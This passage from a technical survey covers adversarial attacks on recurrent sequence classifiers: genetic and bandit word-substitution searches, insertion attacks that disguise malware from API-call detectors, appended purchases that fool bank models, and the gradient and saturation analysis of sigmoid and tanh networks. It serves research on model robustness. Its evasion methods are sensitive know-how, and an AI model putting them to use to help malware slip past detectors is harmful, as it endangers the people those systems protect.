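These gaps may not carry over to an LSTM. The convolutional classifier used 5% dropout when making predictions, randomly switching off some of its units, so the same text could receive different scores in different runs. Lei and colleagues point out that this noise can hide the effect of changing one word, while the effect of changing five at once remains clear. Plain greedy search would not have this problem against a classifier that always gives the same text the same score.

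### Evolving a population of texts

Both greedy methods build on a single altered text, so an unlucky early choice can limit all later ones. A genetic algorithm keeps many altered texts and recombines them. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) presents one for an attacker who sees the classifier's confidence scores but not its weights.

Its basic move changes one word. It draws the word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms, and finds the eight nearest neighbours in an adjusted embedding space. A language model keeps the four that fit the context best, and the attacker inserts whichever most raises the score of the wrong class. The search then proceeds as follows:

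1. Apply the basic move to the original text 60 times to create a population of 60 altered copies.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and stop if the best one changes the prediction.
3. Otherwise, carry the best copy into the next generation unchanged.
4. Fill each of the other 59 places with a child of two copies, drawn with probabilities proportional to their scores. Take each word from one parent or the other at random, then apply the basic move to the child.
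5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to 20 generations.

Weaker copies sometimes become parents, so a change that looks unhelpful can survive until it is combined with another that makes it useful. The first generation takes up to 240 runs of the classifier and each later one up to 296, for a maximum of about 6,200. This maximum stays the same for longer texts, whereas plain greedy search needs more runs.

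Alzantot and colleagues attacked a 128-unit LSTM that classified film reviews with 90% accuracy. They cut the reviews to 100 words and let the genetic algorithm change at most 20% of the words in each. It fooled the LSTM on 97% of 1,000 correctly classified reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. One successful attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters", which changed the LSTM's prediction from 78% negative to 60% positive.

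Repeatedly applying the basic move to the same text succeeded on only 52% of the reviews. Alzantot and colleagues call this baseline greedy, but it picks the word to change at random and optimises only the replacement. A full greedy search compares every position in every round, so the 45-point gap does not show that a genetic algorithm beats one. The genetic algorithm also had many more runs to find a good combination.

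Successful attacks took an average of 43.5 seconds each on one graphics card. *TextAttack* (2020), which describes a software library of published attacks, used only 100 film reviews in its tests because genetic and other population-based attacks can take more than four days to run on 1,000 reviews.

Gradients can reduce the number of times the search has to run the classifier. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) compares the genetic algorithm with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which proposes random edits and accepts or rejects each one by a probability rule. Against a bidirectional LSTM on film reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded 98.7% of the time with about 1,430 runs of the classifier. The sampler without gradients had the same success rate with about 1,370 runs. When gradients guided its proposals, the sampler succeeded 99.9% of the time with about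 750 runs, so most of the reduction came from the gradients, which require access to the model.

### Positions as the arms of a bandit

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has a limited number of plays to divide among several slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, but playing them all equally wastes plays. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) treats each position or feature of the input as a machine, or arm. Playing an arm means changing that feature. The reward is the highest wrong-class score after the change, minus the original score of the true class, plus 1 to keep it from being negative.

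Their method, FEAT, repeats these steps:

1. Rank the features by the size of their gradients and keep the top L.
2. Change each of the L features once and record the reward.
3. For τ steps, choose the feature with the highest value of B_l (defined below), make the change and update the records. Bao and colleagues set τ to a third of the budget.
4. Compute new gradients and start the next round, unless the budget or the time has run out.

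The value of feature l is an upper confidence bound,

B_l = μ_l + √(α σ_l² log t / t_l) + (log t)/t_l

where μ_l and σ_l² are the mean and variance of its rewards so far, t_l is the number of times the search has chosen it, and t is the number of steps taken. The last two terms are a bonus for features with few trials, and α controls part of its size. Suppose that after five steps one feature has a mean reward of 0.9 from four trials and another has 0.8 from a single trial. If the variances are zero, their values are about 1.30 and 2.41, so the search tries the second feature again.

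With M possible values per feature, Bao and colleagues count L × M + τ runs per round, so the total is proportional to the number of rounds. Their full greedy baseline needs more runs than the plain greedy search described above because it combines each new change with every subset of the earlier ones, and the number of subsets doubles each round. For intrusion records with 20 positions and 1,103 actions, this baseline takes 22,060, 41,914 and 79,416 runs in the first three rounds.

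The experiments used LSTMs on Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, intrusion records and medical records, with budgets of 6, 5 and 6 changes respectively. Each cell of the table gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack. OMPGS is a greedy search that uses gradients to narrow the list of features.

| Search | Yelp reviews | Intrusion records | Medical records |
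|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy | 97%; 24,000 | 80%; 37,000 | 84%; 58,000 |
| Gradient-guided (Lei and colleagues) | 78%; 10,000 | 59%; 2,100 | 94%; 204 |
| OMPGS | 96%; 7,000 | 77%; 127 | 94%; 35 |
| FEAT | 97%; 887 | 92%; 111 | 94%; 20 |

The reported query counts do not match the complexity formula. Even with one feature and one round, testing all 1,103 actions would take far more than the 111 queries reported for intrusion records. The program may have tested fewer values or counted a batch of inputs as one query. Still, the running times also show that FEAT is more efficient than full greedy search. On intrusion records, FEAT took 0.28 seconds per attack and full greedy search took 136 seconds.

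Full greedy search, the most thorough method, surprisingly did worse than FEAT on two of the datasets. The limit of 1,000 seconds per attack is a likely reason, since full greedy search averaged 482 seconds on medical records. It had succeeded on every intrusion record when Wang and colleagues allowed it up to an hour, though the two experiments also used different networks. Bao and colleagues gave their LSTM the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so their results do not directly apply to sigmoid and tanh models.

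FEAT had a success rate of 92% on intrusion records, while a variant that picked features at random instead of by gradient had a success rate of 74%. Choosing positions by gradient mattered much less in most of the tests by Yoo and colleagues, but a poor choice of position matters more when only five changes are allowed.

Bao and colleagues also prove a bound on FEAT's expected regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best feature:

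E[R_T] ≤ Σ_l [8(σ_l²/Δ_l + 2) log T + αΔ_l/(α − 2)]

Here σ_l² is the expected variance of feature l's rewards, Δ_l is the gap between its expected reward and that of the best feature, and T is the number of steps. The loss grows only logarithmically with T, but it is measured against the best single feature, not the best combination. This kind of bandit theory also assumes that each arm's payout distribution stays the same, whereas every token change alters the effect of the next. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this drift and restart the bandit search every τ steps to limit it. They support this remedy with measurements, not a proof.

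### What the attacker may write

The choice of candidate list can affect results as much as the choice of search algorithm. Greedy search, allowed to change up to half the words, reduced the accuracy of Kuleshov and colleagues' LSTM on fake news to 37.0%. The same method reduced the accuracy of Lei and colleagues' LSTM to 22.8% when it used their word lists. The two groups trained their networks separately, which may explain part of the gap. To isolate the effect of the algorithm, Yoo and colleagues compared searches that used the same set of permitted changes.

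A loose list of replacement words makes it easier for an attack to succeed, but makes that success less meaningful. In one example from Yang and colleagues, an attack on an LSTM replaced "one" with "bush" in a question about whether to write "no one" or "noone". This changed the model's predicted topic from Education to Politics, but the question no longer made sense.

Lists of supposed synonyms have errors too. In the embedding space that Kuleshov and colleagues used, the nearest neighbours of "bad" include "inclement" and "naughty". One of their attacks, on a Naive Bayes classifier, changed "second worst" Thai food to "second largest", which removed the opinion the classifier was meant to detect. Others changed "Monday" to "Thursday" and "claim responsibility for shooting" to "claim responsibility for filming". The automatic constraints can miss such errors because a fluent sentence with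 a similar average word vector may have a different meaning.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) sorts attacks by the constraints they are supposed to satisfy. Synonym attacks should preserve the text's meaning, keep it grammatical and avoid making readers suspicious. A replacement can meet one constraint and fail another. For example, "wherefore" is a synonym of "why", but a modern reader would notice it.

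Researchers have mostly checked whether human readers still assign the original label to altered texts. Kuleshov and colleagues collected five judgements on each of the original and altered versions of 100 random test texts. When texts were altered to fool the LSTM, readers' accuracy rose from 87% to 93% for spam, fell from 93% to 87% for Yelp reviews and fell from 64% to 58% for news. With so few texts, these six-point differences could be due to chance. Readers also rated the writing quality of both versions similarly, although the originals scored only between 2.4 and 2.7 on a scale of one to five.

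Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label the sentiment of 100 altered film reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The study gives no corresponding figure for unaltered reviews. The volunteers also rated how much each altered text differed from its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues describe the average of 2.23 as a small difference, but it is close to the middle of the scale, which suggests the changes were noticeable.

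### Search attacks since 2025

Recent work on search has focused on reducing the number of queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) combines two ways of finding the most influential word. GreedySelect tests each word separately, while BinarySelect repeatedly divides the text and keeps the more influential part. For a 100-word text, GreedySelect needs about 100 queries and BinarySelect roughly 14, but BinarySelect can select the wrong word when influence is spread over several words. The attacker needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so the method can also attack a recurrent network.

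Some recent attacks are still tested on recurrent classifiers. *LBA* (2026) introduces a hard-label attack, in which the attacker sees the predicted class but no scores, and tests it on a word-level LSTM and a word-level convolutional network. It reports that, of the attacks compared, its own produces the most fluent texts and the ones most similar to the originals, on every dataset and at every query budget. These results measure the quality of the altered texts, not how often the attack succeeds. *PivotAttack* (2026), another hard-label search, includes newer targets: the compact Transformers ALBERT and DistilBERT and the language models Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

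## Attacks with limited access and with inputs that must keep working

Most of the attacks described so far use gradients or at least the classifier's scores, and they may replace any word that has a suitable substitute. Malware authors and bank customers rarely have the model's weights and may learn only whether it raised an alarm. Many of the changes that would fool the model would also break the malware or require editing bank records that the customer does not control.

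### Which changes leave the input working

Many malware detectors run a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and record its API calls (its requests to the operating system). As *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) explains, this works better than inspecting the file when a program hides its code or loads part of it only at run time. Each recorded call is a token, and a classifier labels the sequence malicious or benign.

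Later calls often depend on the results of earlier ones, so removing or replacing a call can stop the program from working. An attacker would have to study each program by hand to find out which calls it does not need. Adding calls is much easier, because most calls can be made in a form that does not affect the rest of the program. The attacker is therefore limited to insertions, so the original sequence x must remain a subsequence of the modified sequence x′, meaning that x′ contains all the tokens of x in their original order.

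Bank records are even more restrictive. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*, point out that a customer who wants a better credit score cannot delete a payment from the bank's history and can only make new ones. New payments usually come at the end, so x must be the beginning of x′.

These rules remove most of the attacker's options but may not make attacks much less successful. When Fursov and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that sorted news headlines by topic, their method lowered its accuracy by 62 percentage points, whether it could make any change or only add words. The additions amounted to 0.51 of the text's length, compared with 0.39 for unrestricted changes. A recurrent network that predicts from its last state may be especially vulnerable, because the final positions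 tend to have the most influence and are where a bank customer can add tokens.

### A generator trained against a substitute

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, applied the substitute-model approach described earlier to recurrent detectors and added a second recurrent network that generates the insertions. They trained the substitute and the generator together:

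1. The generator processes a malicious program's calls. After each one, it assigns probabilities to every possible insertion, including a "null" call, which means inserting nothing.
2. The target detector labels the sequence with the sampled calls inserted, and the substitute learns to predict that label.
3. The substitute receives a Gumbel-softmax version of the same insertions, so gradients can flow back through it to the generator.
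4. The generator's weights change so as to reduce the loss log p − γq, where p is the substitute's probability that the program is malicious and q is the average probability of the null call. A larger γ leads to fewer insertions.

Hu and Tan's substitute was a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sequence in both directions. It used attention, a learned weighted average of the hidden states. They chose this design because it can imitate simpler ones. The six targets were one-directional and bidirectional LSTMs that used the last hidden state, a plain average of the states, or attention. On test programs, the attack reduced the detection rate from 91–94% to about 3% or less for five of the targets. The one-directional LSTM that used the last state still detected 12%, and the substitute had also fit this target poorly.

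Hu and Tan's experiment was very small. They had 180 programs and set aside a fifth for testing, including about 25 malicious ones if the test set had the same mix as the whole set. Each malicious program would then account for about 4 percentage points of the detection rate, so the lowest reported rate, 0.51%, cannot be the share of malicious test programs detected. They also did not check that the altered programs would still run, and an arbitrary insertion could, for example, be a call that ends the program.

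### Transfer between architectures

In *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017) tested a substitute attack on a much larger scale, with 500,000 files, half of them malicious. They excluded harmful insertions and compared each program's behaviour before and after the attack. All 18,000 altered programs still made the original calls in the same order with the same results.

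The substitute, a GRU with 64 units, was first trained on 70 programs labelled by the target. Each later round doubled the training set by adding a variant of every existing example, shifted along the signs of the substitute's gradient and labelled by the target. After five doublings, the set had 70 × 2⁵ = 2,240 examples. To disguise a program, the attack picked a random position, used a version of Papernot and colleagues' sign rule to choose a call to insert there, and repeated this until the target classified the program as benign. The targets classified windows of 140 calls and labelled a program malicious if any window was classified as malicious, so the attack had to get every window classified as benign.

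The attack succeeded on 93% to 100% of detected malware against eight recurrent targets, including simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. It needed fewer than two added calls per program on average against the LSTM. It also worked on a convolutional network (100%) and a random forest (99%), but only about 70% of the time on a support vector machine, a logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees.

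An attack can transfer between models that give different scores, as long as a change that lowers the substitute's score usually lowers the target's too. Training the substitute on the target's labels makes this more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the weaker results to greater differences between the substitute's decision boundary and those targets' boundaries. Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, since a random forest has little in common with a GRU.

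These success rates are higher than transfer alone would give, because the attack queried the target after each insertion and could keep trying. Random changes fooled a fully connected network 50% of the time, compared with 96% for the guided attack. The networks used ReLU in their hidden layers, so the results are only indirect evidence about sigmoid and tanh models.

### The cost in queries

A cloud service may charge for each query or block a client that sends too many. Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues therefore designed an attack that doesn't need a substitute model (*Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers*, 2018). It inserts many calls from generated sequences that resemble those of benign programs, then removes about half of the insertions at a time to find a smaller set that still fools the classifier. The number of queries per window grows with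 the logarithm of the window's length. The table compares the success rates of the two attacks.

| Target | With a substitute | Labels only, 200 queries | Calls added by the labels-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 100% | 90% | 21% |
| LSTM | 99.99% | 88% | 22% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 93% | 76% | 22% |
| Random forest | 99% | 89% | 5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 71% | 59% | 14% |
| Support vector machine | 71% | 60% | 4% |

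Against the LSTM, the new attack used an average of 143 queries per program, compared with 2,258 for the substitute attack. However, it added many more calls, which slow the program down and can make its behaviour look unusual. When the added calls were random instead of benign-looking, success on the LSTM fell from 88% to 42%.

If the target also returns its confidence score, an evolutionary search can use the score to place the insertions better. This raised the attack's success rate on the LSTM to 97.5% with 200 queries. The advantage was much smaller with 100 queries, where the success rate was 85%, compared with 82% using labels alone.

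Which attack needs fewer queries depends on how many programs the attacker wants to disguise. Almost all of the 2,258 queries went into labelling the substitute's 2,240 training examples, which leaves about 18 for the program itself. An attacker who reused the substitute for about 18 or more programs would need fewer queries per program than with the new attack. Rosenberg and colleagues reply that attackers usually have only one program to disguise, and that a service could block them before they finished training a substitute. The exact reduction in queries is also uncertain, because the same paper reports about 18 queries per program in another experiment with what appears to be the same labels-only attack.

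### Bank transactions

In a bank's records, a token is typically a merchant category, such as a grocery store or a cash machine, combined with an amount. Neighbouring purchases need not be related, so an added purchase does not have to fit its context as closely as an added word does. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, treated adding a few small purchases to the end of the history as the realistic attack. The attacked models predicted a client's age group, whether the client would leave the bank, or whether a borrower would default.

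The attacker trained a substitute on 35% of the data, and the bank's model used the other 65%. One attack added random purchases, then used the substitute's gradients to replace them with more damaging ones. The table gives the share of predictions that stayed the same, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. (Fursov and colleagues call this share adversarial accuracy, although their formula also counts predictions that were wrong from the start.)

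| Task | Added purchases | GRU, using its own gradients | GRU, with a GRU substitute | LSTM, with a convolutional substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, first dataset | 4 | 0% | 47% | 30% |
| Age, second dataset | 4 | 5% | 19% | 80% |
| Client leaving | 4 | 35% | 46% | 43% |
| Loan default | 6 | 14% | 44% | 64% |

The attack was weaker on every dataset without access to the target's gradients. The effect of using a substitute with a different architecture is less clear. Fursov and colleagues conclude that it makes attacks markedly worse, but appending purchases worked much better with such a substitute on the first age dataset and slightly better on the client-leaving task. The last two columns also have different targets, so the substitute may not explain the whole difference. The paper's claim that about two changes fool a model at least 80% of the time does not hold for most of its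 black-box results.

Many of these predictions were easy to change because the model had little confidence in them. On the first age dataset, the GRU picked the correct one of four age groups only 56% of the time. The spending limit hardly mattered. When the attack added a single purchase on that dataset, at most 20% of predictions survived at any limit, and raising the limit did not steadily improve the attack.

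A bank may be able to spot such purchases. Fursov and colleagues trained a GRU to distinguish real histories from altered ones, and its accuracy was 97% to 100% when the alterations were added purchases. The gradient-based attack had repeatedly used the same few merchant categories. However, half of the histories in this test were altered. In a real bank, where attacks are rare, even a 1% error rate could produce far more false alarms than detections.

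An attacker can make altered histories harder to recognise by generating them with a language model trained on real ones. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020) tested this against a bidirectional GRU in *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers*. For each input, they adjusted the language model so that its output stayed close to the original but lowered the true class's score on a convolutional substitute for the target. They scored each changed prediction as 1 divided by the number of token changes, then averaged over all inputs.

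On a dataset for predicting a client's gender, HotFlip scored 0.97, meaning a single change was almost always enough to fool the classifier. The best language-model attack scored 0.83. After the researchers retrained the target model on 5,000 adversarial examples, HotFlip's score fell to 0.10, but the language-model attack's fell only to 0.82. Both methods could alter past transactions, though, which a real customer cannot do.

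### Medical records

A plausible change to a medical record has to make sense for the patient. Adding a diagnosis code leaves the file valid, but a doctor may notice that the code contradicts the rest of the history. Wang and colleagues did not include rules to prevent such contradictions. *SurvAttack* (2024) guides its changes with a medical ontology, a structured vocabulary of medical concepts and their relations. It alters the records read by survival models, which estimate the time until an event such as death.

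Black-box access is the more realistic assumption here too. *MedAttacker* (2021) presents a black-box attack on models that predict a patient's future health from past records, and reports a higher success rate on dementia data than LAVA, an earlier white-box attack. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra information, so this result probably reflects a weakness in LAVA's search.

In their language-model experiments, Fursov and colleagues also attacked a classifier that looks for fraud in health-insurance records, which list a drug code and a cost for each visit. All the attacks did poorly, with HotFlip scoring 0.21 and the language-model attacks 0.06 or less. This is weak evidence that the classifier was robust, because only 1.5% of the records were fraudulent. If the tested records had the same mix, the score mostly measures how easily an honest record can be made to look fraudulent.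 A fraudster needs to make a fraudulent record look honest, and an average over all records could hide a high success rate on the fraudulent ones.

### From laboratory detectors to deployed ones

Rosenberg and colleagues built all their targets themselves because they could not obtain a commercial detector of this kind. Their data were also cleaner than what a company would receive, because they kept a file only if either none or at least 15 of about 60 antivirus products flagged it, and they removed malware that tries to detect a sandbox. The attacker knew which calls the detector recorded.

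Commercial products often combine call sequences with features of the file itself. When Rosenberg and colleagues added the text strings found in each file to an LSTM detector's input, the success rate of the attack on calls fell from 96% to 46%. Attacking both kinds of input raised the rate to 82%, so the extra features helped much less once the attacker knew about them and could change them too.

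A program may also make different calls each time it runs, so an attack planned on one recording can fail on the next. *Tarallo* (2025) compares a strategy that relies on the longest recording of a program with one that combines information from all its runs. Each could add up to 800 calls per window, with a total overhead of at most 120%. Of the programs for which at least one strategy found an adversarial sequence, only about 15% were vulnerable to both. A company that tested its detector against only one strategy could miss many of the programs an attacker can disguise.

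Some recent detectors extract API calls from a file without running it. *Delphi Scanner* (2026) describes a convolutional model of this type and tests it on 300 altered malicious files, 100 for each of three techniques that preserve what the program does. One technique adds harmless entries to the file's list of imported functions. The attacker has to change only this list, not the program's behaviour, so it is much easier to keep the program working than when attacking a detector that records calls at run time.

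## How sigmoid and tanh shape smoothness and gradients

Every change to a token passes through an activation function before it affects the hidden state. The function's slope limits how much of the change gets through, and its curvature limits how well a gradient predicts the result. Sigmoid and tanh have known maximum slopes and curvatures, which we can use to bound what an attacker can achieve.

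### Limits on slope and curvature

The slope of each function depends only on the function's own value:

σ′ = σ(1 − σ) and tanh′ = 1 − tanh²

Both slopes are largest at z = 0, where σ is 1/2 and tanh is 0. Differentiating again gives

σ″ = σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ) and tanh″ = −2 tanh (1 − tanh²)

|σ″| reaches its maximum of 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096 where σ = (3 ± √3)/6, and |tanh″| reaches its maximum of 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770 where tanh = ±1/√3. The table also includes ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, for comparison.

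| Activation | Output range | Largest slope | Largest second derivative, in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0 to 1 | 1/4, at z = 0 | 0.096, at z ≈ ±1.32 |
| tanh | −1 to 1 | 1, at z = 0 | 0.770, at z ≈ ±0.66 |
| ReLU | 0 upwards, without limit | 1, for z > 0 | 0 on both sides of z = 0, undefined at 0 |

Both smooth functions are convex below zero and concave above it, which matters for the guarantees on greedy search.

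ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. If a token change moves no unit across its kink, a ReLU network responds linearly and the gradient gives the exact effect. If a unit does cross, the gradient's prediction can be far off, and no curvature bound covers this case. For example, a ReLU unit with a pre-activation of −0.01 has a gradient of zero, but raising the pre-activation by 2 raises the output to 1.99.

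ReLU also has no upper limit, whereas a tanh unit's output can change by at most 2, and a sigmoid unit's by at most 1, however far apart two embeddings are. If the classifier uses only the last hidden state, an attack on a tanh network can therefore change the score s_y by at most twice the sum of the absolute values of the weights in w_y.

### How far one token can move the output

Suppose the attacker replaces x_t with x_t′ and leaves the later tokens alone. If L is the activation's largest slope, then

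‖h_t′ − h_t‖ ≤ L ‖U‖ ‖x_t′ − x_t‖

where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. At every later step s, both versions of the sequence have the same token, so only the previous states differ:

‖h_s′ − h_s‖ ≤ L ‖W‖ ‖h_{s−1}′ − h_{s−1}‖

Applying this T − t times and then multiplying by the output weights gives

|s_y′ − s_y| ≤ ‖w_y‖ (L‖W‖)^(T−t) L‖U‖ ‖x_t′ − x_t‖

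The factor in front of ‖x_t′ − x_t‖ is a Lipschitz constant for that position. It resembles the earlier gradient formula, but uses the largest possible slope at every step instead of the slopes at the original input, so the bound holds however far x_t′ is from x_t. To bound the effect of several substitutions, we can make them one at a time and add the bounds.

In the three-token example, L is 1, W is 0.8 and U is 1. Changing position 1 from a to c moves the embedding by 2.2, so it can move the last state by at most 0.8² × 2.2 ≈ 1.41. The last state actually moves by 0.34, which is about a quarter of the bound and six times the gradient estimate of 0.055. The bound is too high mostly because the average slope of tanh along the path at the last step is 0.38 instead of the 1 used in the bound.

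Although this bound is loose, it proves that three of the six substitutions are harmless. The last state is 0.911, so an attack must lower it by that much to change the prediction. The bounds for changing position 1 to b, position 2 to a and position 3 to b are 0.51, 0.64 and 0.80, all too small. The bounds for the other three substitutions exceed 0.911, so they can't rule out a changed prediction, although only one of those substitutions causes it.

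*Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) gives a general version of this argument. Dividing the classifier's margin (how far the correct class leads) by the largest norm of the Jacobian gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. For token inputs, a replacement can't alter the prediction if its embedding lies within that distance of the original token's embedding. At position 3 in the example, the distance is 0.911, so this guarantee covers b, which is 0.8 away, but not c, which is 2.2 away.

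We can also calculate how the curvature limit changes from step to step. Let p and q be upper bounds on the first and second derivatives of a single unit's state with respect to some token, and let C be the activation's largest second derivative. One more step changes them to

p_new = L|W| p and q_new = C W² p² + L|W| q

For the last token in the example, p is 1 and q is 0.77. For the first token, p falls to 0.64 but q rises to about 1.20. This means the first token can have less influence, but the gradient can be a less accurate estimate of that influence.

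### When a network forgets

If L‖W‖ is below 1, the bound on a token's influence shrinks geometrically as more tokens follow. This holds for a tanh network if ‖W‖ is below 1 and for a sigmoid network if ‖W‖ is below 4.

*Stable Recurrent Models* (Miller and Hardt, 2018) calls a network stable if every update brings any two hidden states closer by at least a fixed factor. The paper proves that such a network has no long-term memory. Starting from a zero state and reading only the last k tokens gives almost the same result as reading the whole sequence, and k grows only logarithmically with the desired precision. In the three-token network, where the factor is 0.8 and the state never exceeds 1 in size, the last 21 tokens determine the state to within 0.01.

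Stability therefore protects a classifier against changes to old tokens, but the bound for the last token contains no factor of L‖W‖, so stability does not shrink it. A bank customer who adds purchases to the end of a payment history is changing the recent tokens, which still affect a stable network's output.

Some classifiers average the hidden states over all T steps instead of using only the last one. Adding up the fading effects then gives a bound of

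‖w_y‖ L‖U‖ ‖x_t′ − x_t‖ / (T(1 − L‖W‖))

for a stable network. The influence of any one token, early or late, shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

A large norm of the recurrent weight matrix W doesn't prove that a token has a lasting influence on the network's state. For example, suppose a network has two units, where the first receives twice the second unit's previous state and the second receives no previous state. The norm of W is 2, so for tanh the bound doubles with every step. But a token's influence disappears after two steps, because nothing feeds back into the second unit. The bound can be reached only if each step passes on its change in the direction that the next step stretches most, which never happens in this network.

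### One network in two forms

Because sigmoid's largest slope is a quarter of tanh's, sigmoid networks may seem inherently more robust. They are not, because the two functions are the same curve on different scales:

tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1

Take any tanh network and define g_t = (h_t + 1)/2, adding 1 to every coordinate. Substituting h_t = 2g_t − 1 into the update rule gives

g_t = σ(4W g_{t−1} + 2U x_t + 2b − 2W𝟏)

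where 𝟏 is a vector of ones. This is a sigmoid network with recurrent weights 4W, input weights 2U, a shifted bias and an initial state of (h_0 + 1)/2. If the output weights double and the output constant falls by w_y · 𝟏, the scores are identical for every input. The conversion also works in reverse.

The three-token network becomes g_t = σ(3.2 g_{t−1} + 2x_t − 1.6), with g_0 = 0.5. For "a b a" its states are 0.881, 0.835 and 0.956, which correspond to the tanh states 0.762, 0.669 and 0.911. The classifier now predicts the positive class when the last state is above 0.5, and the same substitution changes the prediction. The Lipschitz bound on the score is unchanged because the larger weights cancel the smaller slopes.

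The choice between the two functions therefore can't affect what a simple recurrent network is able to represent, but it can affect which network training produces. If both kinds of network start with ‖W‖ = 1, the recurrent factor in the bound after ten steps is at most 1 for tanh but 4^(−10), about one in a million, for sigmoid. The sigmoid network is initially almost insensitive to early tokens and needs much larger weights to retain information about them. Weight decay, a training penalty on the squared weights, makes this harder because the penalty on the sigmoid version of a given tanh network is 16 times as large for the recurrent weights and 4 times as large for the input weights. A trained sigmoid network may well be less sensitive to early tokens, but the cause would be its smaller effective weights, and the equivalent tanh network would be just as robust.

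Despite this equivalence, sigmoid and tanh aren't interchangeable inside an LSTM. Tanh's negative values allow the candidate to lower a cell's content. With a sigmoid candidate, the content could shrink only through the forget gate.

### How saturation hides an effect

A small gradient can mean that the network's output barely depends on a token, or only that its units are on the flat part of the sigmoid or tanh curve. As the three-token example showed, substituting a token can change the units' inputs enough to move them off the flat part.

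The effect is much stronger if we raise the recurrent weight in that example from 0.8 to 1.5 and add a neutral token *n* with an embedding of 0. If the input is *a* followed by ten *n*'s, the first state is 0.762 and the later states settle near 0.859. Each step multiplies the gradient by about 0.4 to 0.5, so the gradient for the first token is about 0.00006. The first-order estimate of the change from replacing *a* with *c* is −0.00013.

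The replacement actually makes the first state −0.834, and the later states settle near −0.859. This changes the prediction, and would still change it after a thousand neutral tokens. The network retains the first token's sign, but the gradient almost vanishes because both settled states are stable against small changes. An attacker who tries c at the first position finds the attack in one run.

Here W is above 1, so the stability guarantee does not apply and the Lipschitz bound is far too large to be useful. A vanishing gradient is evidence of robustness only when a bound over whole-token changes is also small.

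### Gradient masking

Some defences deliberately make gradients uninformative. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2022) does this with saturated sigmoid and tanh functions in convolutional image classifiers. The classifiers apply one of the two functions to every class score before the softmax. During training, they first divide each score by a temperature of 20 or 50. Dropping this division at prediction time pushes the scores far onto the flat parts of the curve.

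For tanh, the gradient of the loss through class k's score z_k is

(P_k − o_k)(1 − tanh² z_k) ∂z_k/∂x

where P_k is the predicted probability and o_k is 1 for the class named in the loss and 0 for the others. An older defence, defensive distillation, makes the first factor almost zero for the true class. That doesn't stop an attacker who aims for a particular wrong class, because P_k − o_k is then close to −1. Saturation makes the second factor almost zero for every class, so it blocks both kinds of gradient attack.

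On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps succeeded on 93.53% of images against a normal network, 2.61% against the sigmoid version and 0.95% against the tanh version. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.95% to 82.37% with sigmoid and 80.15% with tanh.

There are good reasons to doubt that the defended networks were this robust. When Tuna and colleagues doubled the allowed change, the attack success rates rose only to 3.07% and 1.14%. Real robustness normally drops quickly as the allowed change grows. When Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) doubled it for one of their own image classifiers in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, the classifier's robustness fell by more than 25%.

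A white-box attacker can also remove the defence by deleting the final activation, which makes the gradients usable again. Apart from rounding, this leaves every prediction unchanged, because sigmoid and tanh are increasing functions and don't alter which class scores highest. Tuna and colleagues excluded this simple step by assuming that the attacker knows the weights but uses the model as it is. Training with the extra activation may have made the underlying network more robust, but their experiments can't show whether it did.

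Attacks that use only the model's outputs don't need the gradient. Suppose the three-token classifier outputs tanh(20 h_3) instead of h_3. For "a b a", the output is so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1 and gives a gradient of zero, so HotFlip would rank all six substitutions equally. Running the classifier on each substitution still shows that changing position 3 to c changes the output from 1 to −1.

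Saturated outputs can hinder a search that relies only on the model's outputs when the attack needs several changes. In the earlier example with a short list of replacements, no single change lowered the last state below 0.52. After the extra tanh, all three single changes give an output that rounds to 1, so greedy search cannot rank them. The attacker can instead try the three pairs, two of which work. For longer inputs, the attacker needs a search that uses only the predicted label, such as the one Rosenberg and colleagues used against malware detectors, or a substitute model with usable gradients.

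Tuna and colleagues note that Square Attack, an image attack that uses no gradients, can break defences based on gradient masking, but they did not include it in their tests.

### What the gates add

An LSTM uses tanh for its candidate and cell output and sigmoid for its three gates, so the same slope limits apply. But it also multiplies the gates by other values, and one of these products, f_t ⊙ c_{t−1}, can become large. Each step adds new content between −1 and 1, so if the forget gate can reach at most F, the cell state can grow to a magnitude of 1/(1 − F), which is 10 for F = 0.9 and 100 for F = 0.99. A change in the forget gate has a larger effect when the cell state is larger, and Miller and Hardt point out that an LSTM's update has no finite Lipschitz constant unless the cell state is bounded.

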